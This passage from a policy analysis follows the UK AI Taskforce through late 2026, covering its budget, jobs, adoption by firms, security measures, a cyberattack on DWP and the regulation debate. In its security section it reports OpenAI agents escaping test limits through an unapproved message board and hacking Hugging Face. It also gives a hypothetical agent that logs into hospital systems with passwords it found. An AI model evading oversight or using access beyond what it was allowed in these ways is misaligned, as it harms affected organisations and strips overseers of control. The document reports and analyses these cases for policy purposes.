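The Budget confirmed the main sums. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, also lists £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls and £24 million for cyber-security in public services such as hospitals and schools. These additions bring the total to £685 million, but Koopman gives a total of more than £700 million, which may include the £50 million AI fund that worried Loosemore.

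It is also unclear how much of the money is new. The Budget has £205 million for biological threats and incidents involving AI agents, which may include the £115 million Narayan listed for them in September.

The package does little to reduce dependence on America in the short run. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million of computing, model credits and technical help, twice what the government is putting in. This is a good deal for the lab, since the companies have the best models, but its researchers will find it hard to switch to other suppliers later.

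None of the items is labelled as the Taskforce's. AISI's £120 million is the closest, because AISI and the Taskforce are in the same office, but that money pays for testing models. BIST was due to take over the Sovereign AI Unit, but the Cabinet Office announced the Fractile investment in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), so the Cabinet Office may have kept some influence over the fund. The Taskforce would still need Reynolds to agree, and probably the Treasury as well, if it wanted to move £20 million from start-ups to training for small firms.

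### Jobs and pay

Healey said in October that his approach to AI "doesn't leave workers behind". His £10 million a year for jobs pays for research into how AI will change work, not for retraining. Good retraining depends on knowing which jobs will change, so the research would be useful, but people may lose their jobs before it is finished.

In July Byrne had complained that no Cabinet minister had explained how workers, most of whom were "pretty frightened", would share in the gains from AI. He pointed out that wages had stopped keeping up with productivity in about 2004. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, replied that the government was still working on an explanation. She thought AI could raise wages if employers involved their staff and trade unions in decisions about it. Prospect, the civil service union, had asked for similar involvement in government offices.

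Justin Madders, a Labour MP, pointed out that some employers use algorithms to help set pay and that their workers cannot see how the algorithms do this. He asked whether the government would legislate. Dearden did not promise a law, but she had opened a consultation that day on technology that monitors workers, with options ranging from statutory guidance to regulation.

This work belonged to the business department, now BIST, and it also affects adoption. Staff who expect new software to monitor or replace them have little reason to help their employer make it work. The Taskforce can encourage firms to consult their workers, but it would need BIST to make consultation a legal duty.

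### Getting firms to use AI

In *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, Reeves had set the government a target of the fastest AI adoption in the G7. It is unclear whether Healey has kept the target, and progress towards it would be hard to measure. Blair McDougall, then the minister for small business, told the July hearing that firms' use of AI was often "quite widespread but quite shallow". A survey of whether firms use AI would not distinguish a builder's merchant where one person drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has automated its ordering.

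The difference probably explains much of the uncertainty about growth. Koopman reports that the Treasury, citing the OECD, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, output per hour would be about 4% to 14% higher than without AI.

McDougall gave two reasons why small firms hold back. The first is a lack of advice. Many did not use Help to Grow, an earlier scheme that helped with the cost of technology, because they could not get advice at the same time. The second is a fear of being locked into a product. Large firms can be just as unsure about what they need. John Cooper, a Conservative MP, had heard at Newcastle University about a household-name company that asked for AI without knowing what it wanted the AI to do.

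Most of the remedies belong to other parts of government. BIST runs business support and oversees the British Business Bank, which agreed in June to put £150 million into a single fund for hardware start-ups, more than the October package gave Sovereign AI. The Treasury controls taxes and would have to approve any large subsidy. Training depends partly on Skills England, the government's skills agency, which had told the committee earlier that day that what firms needed was not yet in place.

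Businesses also want different things from the government. The CBI, the main employers' group, wanted the Budget to take the cost of old government policies off business electricity bills (*Autumn Budget analysis 2026*, CBI, 2026). The Taskforce cannot do that. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, asks for clear guidelines on using AI responsibly, with records of what it does and human oversight of AI agents (*Autumn Budget 2026*, Callegari, 2026). Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the firm Valliance, also told City AM that companies needed clearer guidance. Guidance is a more promising task for a small central unit, because writing it takes expertise and some authority but not much money, and AISI's staff already know a lot about how AI agents go wrong.

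A central unit can also bring people together. By July McDougall had held three meetings in No.10 with big technology companies, aiming to agree a clearer offer for small firms by the end of the summer. He wanted the companies to make their products work together so that customers could switch between them. Such companies will usually send someone senior to Downing Street, whereas a small business department might struggle to get their attention. However, McDougall held these meetings before the Taskforce existed.

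The Taskforce's best means of promoting growth may be its work on public services, because the public sector is a very large customer. A British company that sells a tool to fifty hospitals has revenue, evidence that the tool works and a better chance of selling it abroad. Sovereign AI's competition and procurement scheme could help such companies develop their products, and the Taskforce could then help them find buyers. When the best tool for a hospital is American, the Taskforce will have to choose between improving public services and promoting growth, and the government has not said which should come first.

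## Security and the Taskforce, September to December 2026

Narayan spent much of the autumn dealing with security, which had not been among the Taskforce's aims in July. That month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. A test run by AISI also went wrong in July. In a letter on 4 September, which the House of Commons published, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what companies had to report after such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

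Three days later Narayan made a written statement to the Commons on AI agents. He said that in each case people had set an agent a task and left it for hours or days to choose its own methods. He also cited tests that AISI had published in May. Since late 2024, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could reliably complete, normally measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every five months. At that rate, the best models would progress from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than five hours in a year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend.

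In September, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about this in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Liam Byrne had evidently heard that Narayan was lobbying the Cabinet for regulation. Narayan replied that he had not sent his colleagues a letter about it, though he had written an article for The Times.

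### The measures of 12 October

Narayan announced his main response on 12 October, in a second written statement and a speech at Imperial College London. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. Narayan concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and gave AISI as a modern example. However, AISI lacks the legal right of entry that the 1833 inspectors had, and has to wait to be invited.

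He also told the audience that Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table because the public expected the government to take AI's risks seriously. In July he had said the seat showed a commitment to AI's importance in general.

The most developed of his measures uses AI to find flaws in government software. In two pilots, the Government Cyber Unit and 18 departments found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories. A repository holds a program's code and a record of every change to it. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could exploit, such as a web form that lets a stranger send commands to the database behind it. A model can read code far faster than a person and suggest corrections, which a programmer should check before installing them.

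The pilots found about two and a half vulnerabilities per repository, but Narayan did not say how many were serious. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, so some may have been harmless. Even so, extending the programme quickly, as Narayan promised, makes sense. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the newest models at hacking, so a department that checks its code with the newest ones has about that long to fix any flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. The method will help less with the oldest systems, where a department may know about a flaw but have no money to fix it.

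Narayan also wanted a plan for incidents in which an AI agent causes serious harm. Suppose a delivery company's agent finds it can book deliveries faster by logging into hospitals' computers with passwords it has found. The hospitals would see what looked like a break-in, and the company might not know it was responsible. Officials would have to trace the agent, find out how many copies were running, and work out whether stopping them would also stop deliveries of medicine. The Cabinet Office expects such an incident to move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), DCMS and AISI were helping to write the plan.

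The third measure was a possible change to the law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require all of these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan was considering whether the new rules should also cover near misses and "loss of control", meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. Covering these would be useful, but the Bill is aimed at organisations that run services rather than companies that build AI models. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had nearly shut down its computers, while the agent's developer would not have to report what it had seen in testing.

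Narayan had a request for developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He said that the government had worked with them and with the United States to keep AISI's early access to models, including at a gathering that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI was now testing the latest generation. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI had access to the Anthropic model that the Financial Times had written about.

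Near the end of the written statement, Narayan wrote that the wider work was "being spearheaded by the AI Taskforce, reporting directly to the Prime Minister". He described this work as using AI for growth and better public services while being resilient to its risks. Growth and better public services had been the Taskforce's aims since July, but resilience was new.

The measures themselves do not clearly show the Taskforce acting as the spearhead. The Government Cyber Unit ran the pilots, three other bodies were helping with the plan for incidents, and the security minister was due to present a National Cyber Action Plan for the whole economy. Narayan did not give the Taskforce a security task of its own. His account of its reporting line also differs from the July arrangement, in which only Vallance reported directly to Burnham. He was probably simplifying, since the government does not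 appear to have announced a change.

The Taskforce's people were more involved than the unit itself. As a minister, Narayan is responsible for AI security, Ilott used to run AISI, and Leung had become the Taskforce's security adviser three weeks earlier. Their work on rogue agents leaves them less time for hospitals and small firms.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions took its online benefits and pensions services down after an intrusion. By Saturday it had confirmed a deliberate attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued, but the online services were still down on 1 December. The department found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, though some of the affected systems held personal information.

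Burnham blamed AI for the attack, but with varying confidence. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that in a single answer to MPs on 30 November, he first said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, then ended with "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". No.10's announcement made only the weaker claim. Nobody in government said whether hackers had used AI to help them or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself, or which agency had reached the conclusion.

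The complaint in KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) is therefore fair. Canada made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and neither government has shown its evidence. They may have good reasons to keep it secret during an investigation. But "AI-enabled" could describe anything from an attack that no human could have carried out to one in which someone used a chatbot to edit a phishing email.

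Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but the NCSC had separately described "a marked rise" in such attacks. It stressed that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

### AISI's letter and the four guardrails

Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, who question the Prime Minister a few times a year. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received from AISI's directors the day before. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also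 wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the process behind the warning. AI agents at the companies already write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people mostly still choose what to study and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which produces better AI. Researchers would call this loop recursive self-improvement if it needed no people.

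This worries people who test models because testing could fall behind development. Suppose a company takes a year to develop a model, and each model helps halve the time needed for the next. The second takes six months, the third three months, the fourth six weeks and the fifth three weeks. If a proper safety test takes five weeks, the fifth model will be ready before anyone has finished testing the fourth. Each model would also do more to shape its successor, so it could pass on a fault that the testers missed.

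Real progress may not follow this pattern. Developers also need chips, electricity and experiments that take a fixed time to run, and AISI accepts that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham's summary was slightly more confident than the passages he read out. He told MPs that full self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to AISI, but in the transcript that Byrne published, it is Burnham's own comment, made after he quoted the letter.

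The attack on DWP is weak evidence for the danger raised in the letter, that developers might be unable to control their own AI systems. Criminals who use AI to break into a department are misusing a tool that does what they want. Stopping them requires better security and faster repairs, but those measures would do little to prevent a loss of control, which depends on what happens inside a few companies, most of them American.

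*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's four proposed guardrails. Byrne told Burnham that they echoed the 18 November report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report identified ten gaps in how Britain controls AI, most of which fit under one of the guardrails.

| Burnham's guardrail | Gaps identified by the MPs |
| --- | --- |
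| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | No power to stop a dangerous system; no enforceable controls on training or on models used inside a company |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents | No compulsory reporting of incidents; too little safety evidence before release; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | No legal right of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims |
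| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; unclear liability and redress |

Unlike the MPs' list, which is about legal powers, Burnham's guardrails are aims for other governments to agree on. He wants them to become a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027. G20 agreements are political promises that no court can enforce. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the coming G20 summit in Miami.

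Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the guardrails, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham answered that "even they are becoming worried" about the pace. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and was due to speak to OpenAI's. He did not tell Byrne that any of them had agreed to anything.

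That day, No.10 published AISI's letter minutes after its own announcement. Burnham also wrote to the Liaison Committee, and No.10 put his letter online in the evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The announcement does not mention the Taskforce.

### The AI Cabinet Committee

The announcement did include a new AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". This remit is close to how Narayan had described the Taskforce's work in October.

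A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, as full Cabinet decisions do. The Prime Minister chooses its members and decides what it covers. It has no budget, and Cabinet Office civil servants prepare its papers and write its minutes. Its members all have other jobs and might meet for an hour every few weeks. The Taskforce has staff who work on AI every day, but it cannot bind anyone. It can, for example, prepare a plan for AI in hospitals, and the committee can require the health secretary to carry it out.

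The two could therefore work well together. In the invented case of a health department reluctant to adopt the £30 million tool for doctors' notes, the matter would previously have reached a group of senior ministers only after Ilott, Narayan and Romeo had all failed to get the tool adopted. Now Ilott's staff could write a paper for the committee's next meeting, and the health secretary would have to defend her refusal in front of Burnham. If Healey or another Treasury minister is a member, the meeting could also settle the funding, as the Vaccine Taskforce's panel of ministers did.

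The committee will probably also direct the Taskforce. In July, the Cabinet Office gave the Taskforce the job of directing the AI strategy, but a group of senior ministers under the Prime Minister is unlikely to leave the big choices to a unit led by a minister of state. This need not be a loss, because ministers are the right people to decide whether public services or British companies should come first when the two conflict.

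But Burnham has so far bypassed the Taskforce on security. AISI wrote to him directly. He asked Romeo, as Cabinet Secretary, to commission a review of every department's cyber defences, and DWP to arrange a second review, of lessons from the attack. If the committee takes its security papers directly from AISI and the NCSC, the Taskforce will have little part in security work except through Narayan and Leung, which would leave it free for the work it was set up to do.

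Vallance may lose the most. Only ministers are normally members of Cabinet committees, so he would need an invitation to attend. As chair, his main advantage was being able to take a problem directly to Burnham, but several secretaries of state may now meet Burnham regularly on the same subject. Much depends on who these ministers are, how often they meet and who writes the papers. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published any of this.

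### Should there be a law?

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the dangers behind this pledge were hypothetical when Labour made it but have since become real. He points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown security flaws. Regulating at the model level means putting duties on the developer of a powerful model, whatever its customers use it for. None of Britain's existing regulators oversees a general-purpose model as a whole.

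Others want to go further. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues for banning systems that even their creators might not be able to control. Human rights campaigners want a broader law that also covers discrimination by the ordinary software that helps decide who gets housing or benefits. Burnham's guardrails mostly concern frontier models and would do little for someone wrongly flagged by such software.

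Narayan says the government will "legislate wherever necessary", but it does not appear to have introduced a bill on frontier AI by early December. He gave one good reason for caution in his October speech when he said that Britain cannot isolate itself, because developers release capable models openly around the world. A strict British law might also lead companies to launch their products here late or not at all, which would hurt the hospitals and firms that the Taskforce wants to help.

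These arguments are stronger against a British power to ban models than against a British duty to report incidents. A company that already investigates its agents' misbehaviour could send the government the results with little extra work, and AISI would no longer have to rely on what companies chose to disclose. Burnham has already asked for prompt reporting in his second guardrail. He could make it law in Britain while he tries to persuade the other G20 members.

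The most important member to persuade is the United States. In September the leaders of OpenAI and xAI backed Anthropic's call to slow AI development, and the White House called the alarm overblown (Linford, 2026, *Rival AI labs converge on a slowdown, Washington balks*). A slowdown would cost the leading companies a great deal, though it might also protect them from new rivals, and companies have reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products are. AISI, which sells nothing, reached a similar view in November. Its "highly uncertain" is a better answer to the White House than a confident prediction, since a government can reasonably prepare for a disaster that may not happen.

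### Doubts about the state

Other critics accept that the risks are serious but doubt that the British state can manage them. Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, predicted in July that Burnham would regret spreading responsibility for AI across four departments. He has a point, since the October measures already needed AISI, the NCSC and two departments to work together. The new committee may be partly an attempt to repair this fragmentation.

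When the government published a plan to secure its own computers in January 2026, it admitted that years of effort had failed and that it could not meet its target of securing every public organisation against known vulnerabilities by 2030. Ministers have repeatedly delayed the separate National Cyber Action Plan for the wider economy and now intend to publish it on 9 December.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the same weakness. Its new rules do not clearly cover government services such as DWP's, and the amendment No.10 announced after the attack only commits the government to reviewing whether they should. Ministers would have a stronger case for demanding fast reporting from water companies if they accepted the same duty themselves.

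On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026) says the worry is that an AI-related disruption could leave millions of people unable to get at their money. The advice is sensible for anyone who can follow it, but less useful to people whose only regular income is a DWP payment into one account. They would suffer most if the next attack on the department stopped the payments as well as the website.
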